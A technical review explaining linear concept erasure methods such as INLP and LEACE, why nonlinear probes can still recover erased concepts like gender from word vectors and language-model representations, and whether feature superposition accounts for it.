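# Why concepts can still be recovered after linear erasure: superposed features or nonlinear structure

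## What linear concept erasure removes and what superposition means

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person in a biography or whether a word is a noun. Fairness researchers use erasure to stop classifiers from relying on gender or race, while researchers who study how networks work remove a concept to see how the network's behaviour changes. The methods with the strongest guarantees are linear, meaning that they prevent any classifier that uses a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates from predicting the property. Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the concept, and the reason is not settled. This is partly because the answer depends on how networks store concepts, and a leading account of that, superposition, comes from a different line of research.

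### Representations, probes and guardedness

At each layer, a network holds a representation of its input, which is a list of numbers. We can picture a representation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) worked with 13 language models whose representations ranged from 896 to 5,376 numbers.

A single coordinate of that space usually means little on its own. To find out whether the representation carries a concept, a researcher labels each input (for example, 1 for a feminine noun and 0 for a masculine one) and trains a second, smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the representation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also compute quantities such as the square of a coordinate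 or the product of two coordinates.

Whether an erasure has worked depends on which probes are used to test it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of vectors "guarded" for a label, relative to a class of classifiers, when no classifier in that class predicts the label better than guessing the majority class. Linear guardedness is guardedness relative to the class of all linear classifiers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) later defined guardedness in terms of information. The definition compares the uncertainty in the label with the lowest cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers) that any classifier in the class reaches using the representation, and requires the first minus the second to be below a small tolerance.

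The same paper pictures four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose that opposite quadrants share a label and that the clusters are equally large, with centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for one class and at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the other. A linear probe trained on these points learns nothing about the label, but the product of the two coordinates is positive for the first class and negative for the second. A four-way linear classifier can also output the highest-scoring quadrant, and a second classifier given only those outputs can then recover the label in full. Taking the highest score is the only nonlinear step needed.

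### INLP: erasing by repeated projection

*Null It Out* also introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which is a loop. One begins by training a linear classifier to predict the label. For a two-valued label the classifier amounts to a weight vector u, and its score for a representation x depends only on how far x extends along u. The next step subtracts that component from every representation, replacing x with

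x − (u·x / u·u) u.

The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so it can no longer tell inputs apart. The vectors for which the sum is zero form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. One then trains a new linear classifier on the edited representations, projects out its direction too, and repeats the process until a new classifier does little or no better than chance.

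One round of INLP is rarely enough, because several directions can each capture part of the relation between representation and label. In practice, it can take dozens. Each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection, and for a two-valued label each round removes one dimension. When a small nonlinear network still recovered gender from the edited word vectors with 85.0% accuracy, Ravfogel and colleagues described the result as expected, since INLP aims only to stop linear classifiers from recovering the label.

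### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

INLP approaches linear guardedness by trial. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what the condition amounts to. Write the label as a vector z with a 1 in the position of the input's class and 0 elsewhere. Their theorem is that no linear predictor of z from x beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean representation:

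E[x | class k] = E[x] for every class k.

The class means are all equal exactly when the cross-covariance between x and z is zero, because the covariance between a coordinate of x and the indicator for class k equals the probability of class k times the gap between that class's mean and the overall mean on that coordinate.

If all classes have the same mean input, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, provided the loss is convex. A loss is convex when the loss at an average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their losses, as with squared error and cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on the inputs of one class is at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction equals its prediction at the class mean. Replacing every input with its class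 mean therefore cannot increase the expected loss. When the class means are all equal, this replacement makes the prediction the same for every input, so the original predictor's expected loss is at least that of a constant predictor.

Conversely, if a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at that guess. With two classes, this gradient is the negative covariance between x and the label, so the covariance is zero and the class means are equal.

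The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, suppose one class always has the value 0 on some coordinate, while the other has the value 1 three times in four and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of the inputs correctly when the classes are equally common. A probe trained in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy, would not find that threshold, since its best weights are zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ranking measures in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*: some linear scores can still be informative when the class means are equal, although an optimal linear probe fitted to the same data outputs a constant. They also caution that LEACE estimates its means and covariances from a sample, so its guarantee holds on that sample but not automatically on new data.

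The eraser itself has a closed form:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x]).

Here x is one representation and E[x] is the mean over the data. W is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of the covariance matrix of x. Multiplying by W gives the data equal variance in all directions. P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the columns of W Cov(x, z), which are the directions in which the whitened points covary with the label z. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W (the ordinary inverse, where one exists) and undoes the whitening. From right to left, the formula centres x, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the label, maps that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from x. For a two-valued label, that part lies along a single direction. Among all affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) that produce linear guardedness, this one moves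 the representations least in mean squared distance.

LEACE is an oblique projection, which surprised people used to INLP. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But linear guardedness only requires the map to send the columns of Cov(x, z) to zero, and leaves open the subspace where the points land. Take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the class means differ only in the first. The orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second, sending (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), so the points land on a slanted line. The classes already had the same mean for x₂, so they now have the same mean for both coordinates. The mean squared change is 0.36, compared with 1 for the orthogonal projection.

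The theorem also explains why INLP has to repeat its projection step. With two classes, erasure requires removing the direction of the difference between the class means. INLP instead removes the classifier's weight vector, which generally points in a different direction because a good classifier also accounts for noise in the coordinates and correlations between them. Part of the difference between the means therefore remains after the projection, and the next classifier can use it. LEACE removes the whole difference in one step, so applying it again to the same data changes nothing.

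### What equal means leave in place

The theorem constrains only the class means. Suppose that on some coordinate the masculine nouns cluster tightly around zero while the feminine nouns scatter widely on both sides of it. The means match, so LEACE has nothing to remove there, but a probe that squares the coordinate can still predict the label. Classes with equal means can also differ in how their coordinates correlate. In the four-quadrant picture, the two coordinates rise and fall together in one class and move in opposite directions in the other.

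LEACE applies one affine map to every input, so it transforms the covariance matrices of both classes in the same way. The difference between the matrices disappears only along the few directions that the map flattens. Avitan and colleagues follow LEACE with a projection that removes the two directions along which the class covariances differ most, because a nonlinear probe can use those differences to recover the concept. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) likewise combines LEACE with a separate quadratic step. Even if the covariances matched, a nonlinear probe might still recover the concept, because two classes can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes, such as a single cluster and a ring of smaller ones.

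A concept can also be recovered within subgroups, because guardedness is defined over a whole dataset. When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they noted that a dataset of biographies might be guarded for gender while gender remained predictable among the nurses alone. He and colleagues have since proved that this problem is hard to avoid when a two-valued task label, such as a diagnosis, is statistically associated with the two-valued attribute to be hidden. In that case, the representation cannot be linearly guarded both over the whole population and within each diagnosis unless it gives up all its linear information about the diagnosis. A nonlinear probe can exploit the linear information left within subgroups by working out which subgroup an input belongs to and applying a different linear rule in each.

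Mathematically, then, linear erasure can leave plenty of leftover information, meaning whatever a nonlinear probe can still recover about the concept. But there was good reason to expect little of it in trained networks. Belrose and colleagues defended linear erasure partly by citing research in which networks encode features in linear subspaces, which suggested to them that fundamentally nonlinear methods might be unnecessary. If networks do encode features this way, leftover information needs explaining. However, a network may have far more features to store than it has dimensions, which complicates this account.

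### Superposition and interference

A feature, in this literature, is a property that one takes the network to represent, with a value for each input: "mentions a dog", for instance, or "is written in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in the representation and that the directions simply add up. Writing h for the representation, fᵢ for the value of feature i and wᵢ for its direction,

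h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ.

This is linear encoding. The step from the values fᵢ to the representation is linear, but the network may compute those values from the text in any way, including nonlinearly.

A space of m dimensions has room for m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features in that space, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and found that the result depended on sparsity, or how often each feature is zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

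Overlap has a price, which becomes visible when one tries to read a feature back. Suppose that a linear readout for feature i uses the vector vᵢ. Then

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, where the sum runs over all j other than i.

The leading term is the signal. The sum is interference from other active features in the readout for feature i. It can raise or lower the reading, and if few features are active at once, most of its terms are zero on any given input.

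Interference need not be harmful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. They found that correlated features could help to reconstruct each other. For example, the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The paper also formally defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy, since overlap without recovery would just be lost information. The paper measures recovery with R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's average.

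### Linear encoding does not guarantee linear accessibility

The definition does not specify what kind of decoder recovers the features, and this matters a good deal for erasure. Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote that one benefit of linear representations is that they make features "linearly accessible", so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear encoding does not imply linear accessibility. Linear encoding is a condition on how the representation is built from the features, while linear accessibility requires that each feature have a vector whose dot product with h gives the feature's value, up to a small error.

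Linear probes can recover features even when their directions overlap. For example, the directions (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy" are far from perpendicular. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy direction, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so the two probes recover both features exactly. Garg and colleagues point out that the probe for one feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of another, but the feature directions themselves can be close together.

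With more features than dimensions this trick runs out, because in general no vector is perpendicular to all the competing directions at once. A linear reader then has to live with some interference, whereas a nonlinear reader may be able to filter it out, and can manage with a narrower layer as a result. The smallest case, from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, has two features on one axis. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and they point in opposite directions:

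h = f₁ − f₂.

The nonlinear decoder uses the function ReLU(t), which returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2.

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | p + ½ |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | p − ½ |
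| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | p |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel, so its mean squared error is p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so R² is 1 − p/(1 − p). This is about 0.89 when each feature is active 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is active 1% of the time, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

The linear decoder does not benefit in this way. Whatever the value of p, half the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and a linear function of h cannot separate them. Its R² is exactly ½, the highest any linear decoder can reach. In the third row, f₁ is 0, as it is in the first, but f₂ is active and the linear estimate of f₁ falls well below its average. ReLU removes that drop. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear probe does not necessarily mean the feature is absent.

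If we take f₁ as the concept label and apply LEACE to h, the class means differ by 1 and h has only one axis, so removing that difference moves every input to the overall mean. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then recover either feature, so this example doesn't show that superposition explains what survives erasure. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nonlinear probes often recover the concept from them even after the class means have been made equal. These probes may be reading linear features whose directions overlap. It is also possible that the concept was never the coefficient of a single direction, or that the label covers several correlated features, each with its own direction.

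## How much of a concept survives linear erasure

After linear erasure, probes recover anywhere from none of a concept to nearly all of it. The results vary partly because the representations differ and partly because researchers train and test their probes differently. Researchers need to separate these two effects before they can use the results to decide between superposed features and nonlinear structure.

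### Gender in word vectors after INLP and mean projection

The 85.0% that Ravfogel and colleagues reported in 2020 came from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. They took the 150,000 most common words and measured how far each word's vector extended along the direction from "she" to "he". The 7,500 words furthest towards "he" became the male-biased class, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" became the female-biased class, and 7,500 words that extended very little either way became a neutral class. They held out 30% of the words for testing and ran INLP for 35 rounds. Before erasure, a linear classifier told male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Afterwards it scored 49.3%, where guessing gives 50%. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units reached the 85.0%.

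The linear probe scored perfectly before erasure because of how the labels were defined. A word's class is the side on which it falls along one direction, so the probe only has to find that direction. Once the direction is removed, a probe can beat chance only by using other coordinates that are statistically related to it. A linear probe could no longer beat chance, which suggests that the remaining relation is nonlinear.

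Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment with a much simpler eraser. Mean projection removes each vector's component along the difference between the two class means, which makes the means equal. By the equal-means theorem, which came a year later, this is all that linear guardedness requires. One projection is enough for two classes, and two are enough when the neutral words form a third. After mean projection, the linear probe's accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 34.9% after INLP and about 33.3% for guessing among three classes. The nonlinear probe reached 81.6%.

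The gap between 85.0% and 81.6% is weak evidence about which method is better. Haghighatkhah and colleagues took the INLP figure from the 2020 paper after closely reproducing its results, and small networks vary from one training run to the next. Dozens of rounds of INLP left about as much of the concept as one or two well-chosen projections did.

### LEACE on biographies, tweets and language models

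Even more of the concept survived in later measurements with LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used LEACE as a baseline for their own nonlinear method. They trained small neural networks as probes and averaged the test accuracy over five runs. Their word data were about 22,000 GloVe vectors, again with labels based on a gender direction. They also used Bias in Bios, a collection of 399,423 online biographies labeled with the subject's gender and one of 28 occupations. They turned each biography into a vector of 768 numbers with BERT, an older language model. Their third dataset was 176,000 tweets with a "race" label that records dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English. They encoded the tweets with DeepMoji, which other researchers had tuned to predict sentiment.

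| Concept | Representation | Chance | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, two classes | GloVe | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Gender, three classes | GloVe | 33.3% | 100.0% | 81.1% |
| Gender of biography subject | BERT | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Dialect of tweet | DeepMoji | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

On the biographies, LEACE removed one dimension out of 768 and lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, which is higher when the label is harder for a probe to extract. For the biographies, it rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits after LEACE, compared with more than 190 when a nonlinear eraser brought the probe close to chance. So LEACE made gender somewhat harder to learn, but a probe with plenty of data ended up nearly as accurate as before.

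Mean projection and LEACE both equalise the class means, yet a nonlinear probe still recovered gender from word vectors with 81.6% accuracy in one study and 96.3% in the other. The studies used different words, projections and probes, any of which could account for the gap. A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the information left after erasure, because a better probe might recover more.

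This matters for interpreting the results from newer models, which look milder. Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE at the middle layer of their 13 language models for three concepts: gender in the same biographies, whether a chatbot's response is safe, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each concept, they used 12,000 examples, including 7,200 for training and 2,400 for testing, and a probe with 128 hidden units. Averaged over the models, the probe's accuracy after LEACE was 74.3% for gender, 73.2% for safety and 69.3% for sycophancy. Always guessing the most common class would have given 53.9%, 51.0% and 56.0%.

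The BERT probe had roughly 260,000 training biographies, about 36 times as many as the probe for newer models, so the gap between 98.6% for BERT and 74.3% for newer models doesn't establish that newer models retain less gender information.

The averages also combine very different results from individual models. For gender, probe accuracy ranged from chance in Gemma-3-12B to 88.9% in Llama-3.2-3B. For sycophancy, it was at chance in four models and 92.0% in Mistral-7B. The probe fell to chance in five of the 39 combinations of model and concept.

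In at least one of those five cases, the probe missed information that LEACE had left in place. On Gemma-3-12B, the gender probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly what it would get by giving every input the same label. After Avitan and colleagues added their projection against covariance differences, a new probe scored 60.6%. A projection can't add information about gender, so whatever the second probe used was already there after LEACE.

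The same extra projection brought average accuracy on sycophancy down to 56.3%, which is close to chance, but left accuracy at 68.7% on gender and 62.5% on safety. So for sycophancy, almost everything this probe could find after LEACE depended on a few directions.

INLP did somewhat better than LEACE in these experiments, leaving probe accuracy an average of 13.6 percentage points above the majority-class rate, compared with 18.6 for LEACE. The gap was much larger for sycophancy in Mistral-7B, with 0.3 points left after INLP and 37.0 after LEACE. Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear erasure, which fits most of their INLP results but not those for LEACE on its own. The comparison slightly favors INLP because, for each model, they considered the rounds that did limited damage to a second task and reported the one that left the least of the concept recoverable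 on the test data.

The nonlinear probe recovered less from images. The same researchers erased 40 facial attributes, one at a time, from vectors representing photographs of celebrities. The vectors came from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy was on average 6.4 points above the majority-class rate, and it was at chance for 16 attributes. After INLP, it was 5.5 points above that rate on average and at chance for 26 attributes. Some attributes remained much more recoverable than average. For "attractive", the probe was still 15.3 points above the majority-class rate after LEACE.

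### Linear signal that the eraser missed

All of these figures come from nonlinear probes, which can also use linear signal. If the eraser left some linear signal behind, the probe's score mixes linear and nonlinear signal.

LEACE and mean projection estimate the class means from a sample, and the estimates contain errors. Let e be the error in the estimated difference between two class means. If the classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, and the sample contains n₁ independent examples of one class and n₀ of the other, the expected squared length of e is

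E‖e‖² = tr(Σ) (1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Every coordinate adds to the error, so high-dimensional representations need large samples.

Suppose a representation has 1,536 coordinates, each varying independently within a class with standard deviation σ. With 60 examples per class, the expected squared error in the estimated difference between the class means is about 51σ², so the error is about 7σ long. If the true difference is also 7σ long, the estimated direction will typically be about 45 degrees off, and mean projection will leave roughly 5σ of the true difference. With 768 coordinates and more than 100,000 examples per class, as in the biographies, the error shrinks to about a tenth of σ.

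Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested erasers in this small-sample setting. They instructed three language models to display either a trait, such as humour or sycophancy, or its opposite, and collected 200 representations for each model and trait. They fitted the eraser on 120 of these, trained a new linear probe on another 40 and tested it on the last 40. Averaged over seven traits, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 50%) fell from 89.3% to 66.3% after LEACE and to 66.9% after removing 20 INLP directions. Removing one or 20 random directions hardly changed accuracy, so the erasers had found relevant directions, though they had not removed all the linear signal.

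A linear probe trained on the data used to fit the eraser would not have revealed this, because LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can recover the concept from those data, no matter how much linear signal remains in the wider population.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, built their study around this problem. They used one part of the data to fit the eraser, a second to train linear probes and a third to test them. They applied this to BERT, with the same biographies, and to HuBERT, a speech model. The results for LEACE vary a great deal:

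| Concept | Representation | Majority class | Linear probe before | Linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 53.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| Gender | BERT tuned to predict occupation | 53.5% | 96.1% | 68.5% |
| Occupation | BERT | 30.0% | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| Occupation | BERT tuned to predict occupation | 30.0% | 84.1% | 38.0% |
| Speech sound | HuBERT | 7.8% | 87.8% | 29.6% |
| Speaker | HuBERT | 2.7% | 79.9% | 54.4% |

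The result in the last row comes from testing the eraser on new speakers, not from sampling error. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser on recordings of 40 speakers and probed for the identity of 40 others. Equalising the means of the first group does not constrain the means of the second, so a great deal of purely linear information about the new speakers remained, despite the proof behind the method. When they used the same recordings for the eraser and the probe, accuracy dropped to 2.7%, exactly the majority-class rate. Fitting the eraser on 1,172 speakers, while still removing only 40 dimensions, brought accuracy on the unseen speakers down to 39.7%.

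The 58.6% accuracy for gender in BERT is harder to explain. On a dataset of this size, sampling error in the means should add less than one percentage point to the majority-class rate. Some of the excess may arise because the equal-means theorem does not cap accuracy, which is not a convex loss.

### Which results count as nonlinear leftover

To attribute a probe's success to nonlinear information that survived erasure, one needs to know what the probe would score with no information about the concept, whether linear signal could explain the score, and whether the probe detects the concept or only recognises the inputs.

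Comparing accuracy with the majority-class rate deals with the first of these problems. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe for sycophancy scored 67.5% after LEACE. Because 67.5% of the examples had the same label, the probe had recovered nothing, even though its score was well above 50%. Rare attributes raise the opposite problem. If only 2% of faces have some attribute, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time, and a probe that has recovered some information may not beat it. The zeros among the facial attributes are therefore weak evidence of complete erasure. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems.

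The most direct way to rule out linear signal is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same fresh data and compare them. None of the nonlinear results above used quite this design, but fitting the eraser and training the probe on the same data also offers some protection. If the class means are exactly equal on the probe's training data, the probe has no overall linear trend to learn from, so anything it learns must depend on nonlinear structure in those data. If it then succeeds on held-out test data, that structure was not just an accident of the sample. Sharing data is therefore a fairly cautious way to test whether nonlinear information remains, though it is a poor way to test whether the eraser worked.

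Control labels address the third concern. Suppose the concept is grammatical gender and the same nouns appear in the training and test sentences. A powerful probe could identify each noun and output the gender it learned for that noun in training, even if the representation contained no information about gender itself. To check for this, researchers can assign each noun an arbitrary label, the same wherever the noun appears, and train the probe to predict that label instead. If the probe succeeds on the test sentences, it can memorise labels for individual nouns, so its success at predicting gender is weaker evidence that the representation encodes gender. Keeping the test nouns out of the training data prevents this memorisation from helping. Razdan and Balamurugan similarly held out whole questions and, in a second analysis, whole instruction templates.

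Gender in the biographies passes most clearly. With BERT vectors from the same dataset, a linear probe on fresh data reached 58.6% after LEACE, and a nonlinear probe in the other study reached 98.6%. The two studies trained their probes differently, but that is very unlikely to explain a 40-point gap, and the sample was far too large for errors in the means to matter. Each biography describes one person, so a probe would have little opportunity to look up labels, although it could use the person's occupation as a clue to gender.

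The GloVe results also hold on words the probe has not seen, because each word has only one vector. After INLP, the linear classifier was at chance, while the network reached 85.0% accuracy. The dialect result is also far above chance on thousands of held-out tweets, but there is no matching linear probe result on fresh data.

Across the 13 language models, average probe accuracy for gender and safety is about 20 points above the majority-class rate. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of each accuracy is only about one point, so chance can't explain the gap. Chance also can't explain the sycophancy results in the nine models where the probe beat the majority-class rate. For the facial attributes, we can rule out chance for the group but not for most attributes individually, because 300 test images leave a standard error of two or three points wherever the classes are fairly balanced.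 Avitan and colleagues compared their probes with the majority class, not with control labels, so lookup is harder to rule out here than for GloVe.

Razdan and Balamurugan, and Naowarat and colleagues, used linear probes, so what they found after erasure, including the 54.4% for speakers, doesn't count as nonlinear leftover. Larger or more varied samples should come before any explanation based on superposition or nonlinear structure.

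## The superposition explanation: linear features that overlap

After LEACE, a nonlinear probe still identified the subject's gender in 98.6% of the biographies, which is too high for sampling error to explain. The superposition explanation is that the concept is still encoded linearly, in its own direction, but that direction overlaps with others. Erasure stops linear probes from recovering the concept, but a nonlinear probe can still recover it by filtering out much of the interference.

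### Nonlinear readouts can work in fewer dimensions

The argument depends on how many dimensions a network needs to store its features in readable form. Suppose there are m features, at most k of which are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for one linear map to read every feature to within a fixed error on every such input. They also proved that any representation needs at least about k² log(m/k) / log k dimensions to do this, so the growth with k² is nearly unavoidable.

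Random directions show why k² log m dimensions are enough. In d dimensions, the dot products between random unit vectors are roughly 1/√d in size. A readout along a feature's direction returns the feature's value plus interference from up to k other active features. If no dot product exceeds μ in size, the interference is at most kμ. Keeping it below an allowed error ε requires μ to be below ε/k, and because μ shrinks as 1/√d, the number of dimensions must grow as k²/ε². The factor log m comes from requiring every pair of the m directions to have a small dot product.

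The lower bound is harder to prove because the best readout vector for a feature can differ from the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues considered the m-by-m table of dot products between readout vectors and feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A low-rank table with such a diagonal must have some sizeable entries off the diagonal, and the same is true of the smaller table for any large enough subset of the features. If d is too small, at least 2k other features therefore interfere with some readout. At least k of them shift its value in the same direction, so when those k are active together, the readout's error exceeds the permitted limit.

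Nonlinear readouts can recover features from fewer dimensions than linear readouts can. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries, and its classical results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice when at most k of the m features are active. The readout picks the combination of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among those that add up to the representation. With suitable feature directions, this is exactly the combination that produced the representation.

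In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue on this basis that sparse coding, which looks for such combinations, can recover features from superposition. They also tested whether an image model encodes features linearly. Its representation of a picture containing an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its representations of each alone. Across ten further examples, the model's representations added up in this way significantly better than a baseline, but raw pixels did not.

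Two 2026 papers extend the argument to probes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes are insufficient under superposition and that recovering the underlying features requires sparse nonlinear inference. Vompa, in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, adds that transformers can in principle perform this kind of inference, so a language model could pack features too densely for a linear readout, and a linear test would then miss much of what the network stores.

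The gap in width is less decisive for probes because their accuracy is an average over inputs, while the k² bound guarantees a small error on every possible input, even when all the interference has the same sign. Vompa showed that with random feature directions and a fixed set of k active features, about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. Interference terms with random signs partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as √k, and the required width grows as k.

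Suppose there are 100,000 features, with at most 20 active at once, an error limit of ½ (enough to tell 0 from 1) and a 1% chance of failure. The formula in Garg and colleagues' construction gives about 88,000 dimensions, and Vompa's gives about 2,700. Both widths are sufficient, so the true requirements may be lower. The 13 language models that Avitan and colleagues tested have between 896 and 5,376 dimensions, so a linear readout might well work in many of them.

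Adding a single ReLU to a linear readout doesn't help much either. Garg and colleagues proved that a bias and an increasing activation function leave the required width essentially unchanged for deciding whether a feature is present. An increasing function never reverses the order of two scores, so a threshold on the linear score can make the same decision. This is true even of the two opposite features on one axis. ReLU greatly improved the estimate of each feature's value there, but a linear probe with a threshold at ½ would label exactly the same inputs as active. To detect features better than a linear probe does, a nonlinear probe has to combine several hidden units.

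The superposition explanation also has a simpler difficulty. Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if a linear decoder can recover it to the stated accuracy, and nonlinearly superposed if only a nonlinear decoder can. The gap in width matters for nonlinearly superposed features, but a linear probe identified gender in BERT's representations with 99.1% accuracy before erasure, so any interference did not prevent a linear readout.

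### Superposition as an explanation for failed erasure

*The superposition hypothesis*, a short personal note from June 2025, explicitly links superposition to erasure. It suggests that superposition explains why a concept is hard to remove fully from a network. Several circuits encode the same concept, on this account, so when one is removed the model uses another. The author calls this "a natural speculation" and reports no test of it. The claim is also more about redundancy than about overlapping directions.

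Researchers who measured leftover information have explained it in other ways. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) used LEACE to split representations into a part that carries the concept and a part that should not, but the second part still contained information about it. The paper attributes this to either spurious correlations or nonlinear encoding, and says it is difficult to determine empirically which is responsible.

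The same experiments found a good deal of unrelated information in the one-dimensional concept part, which the paper takes as a sign that the concept's features are highly correlated with others. Overlapping directions could produce the same result without any correlation, because the component of h along one feature's direction includes interference from other features. The finding is therefore compatible with superposition, but it doesn't explain why the concept could still be recovered elsewhere, since it concerns only what else the erased direction contained.

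*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests edited representations with a small ReLU network and with separate linear probes inside each task class. It notes that if the task and the concept are correlated, preserving task information may necessarily leave the concept somewhat predictable.

Superposition in large language models is still partly an assumption. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, describe it as commonly assumed and test one of its consequences. In theory, a network that computes with superposed features must correct errors, and the correction must treat feature directions differently from arbitrary ones. They perturbed activations inside language models and reported evidence for such correction. This supports the premise that language models use superposition,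 but it doesn't directly test whether superposition explains the information LEACE leaves behind, which has so far been argued more than tested.

### Independent features leave nothing to recover

We can, however, calculate what exact erasure does to superposed features. The following result is derived here from the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, not taken from a paper. Let the representation be

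h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ,

where f₁ is the concept and the label z is 1 when f₁ is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose that f₁ is statistically independent of all the other features taken together. The others may depend on one another in any way. The covariance between the representation and the label is

Cov(h, z) = Σ wᵢ Cov(fᵢ, z) = w₁ Cov(f₁, z),

because every other feature has zero covariance with z. The class means therefore differ along w₁ and along no other direction, even if w₁ overlaps with every other feature direction.

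Write P for the whole linear part of an affine eraser and b for its constant. The eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends Cov(h, z) to zero, which here means that Pw₁ = 0. The erased representation is then

r(h) = f₂Pw₂ + … + fₘPwₘ + b.

What remains after erasure depends only on features independent of the concept f₁, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict f₁ better than guessing. This holds for LEACE, mean projection and INLP if the erasure is exact.

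A nonlinear readout does better than a linear one because it can separate the contribution of f₁ from those of other features. Once Pw₁ = 0, f₁ no longer contributes anything, so the gap in width does not affect this result.

Redundant copies of a feature do not change the result. If the network also stores f₁ along a second direction u, the two contributions add up to f₁(w₁ + u), which is a single feature along a single direction, so an exact eraser removes all of it. Imperfect copies, whose values agree on most inputs but not all, are separate features that depend on one another, so the independence assumption no longer holds.

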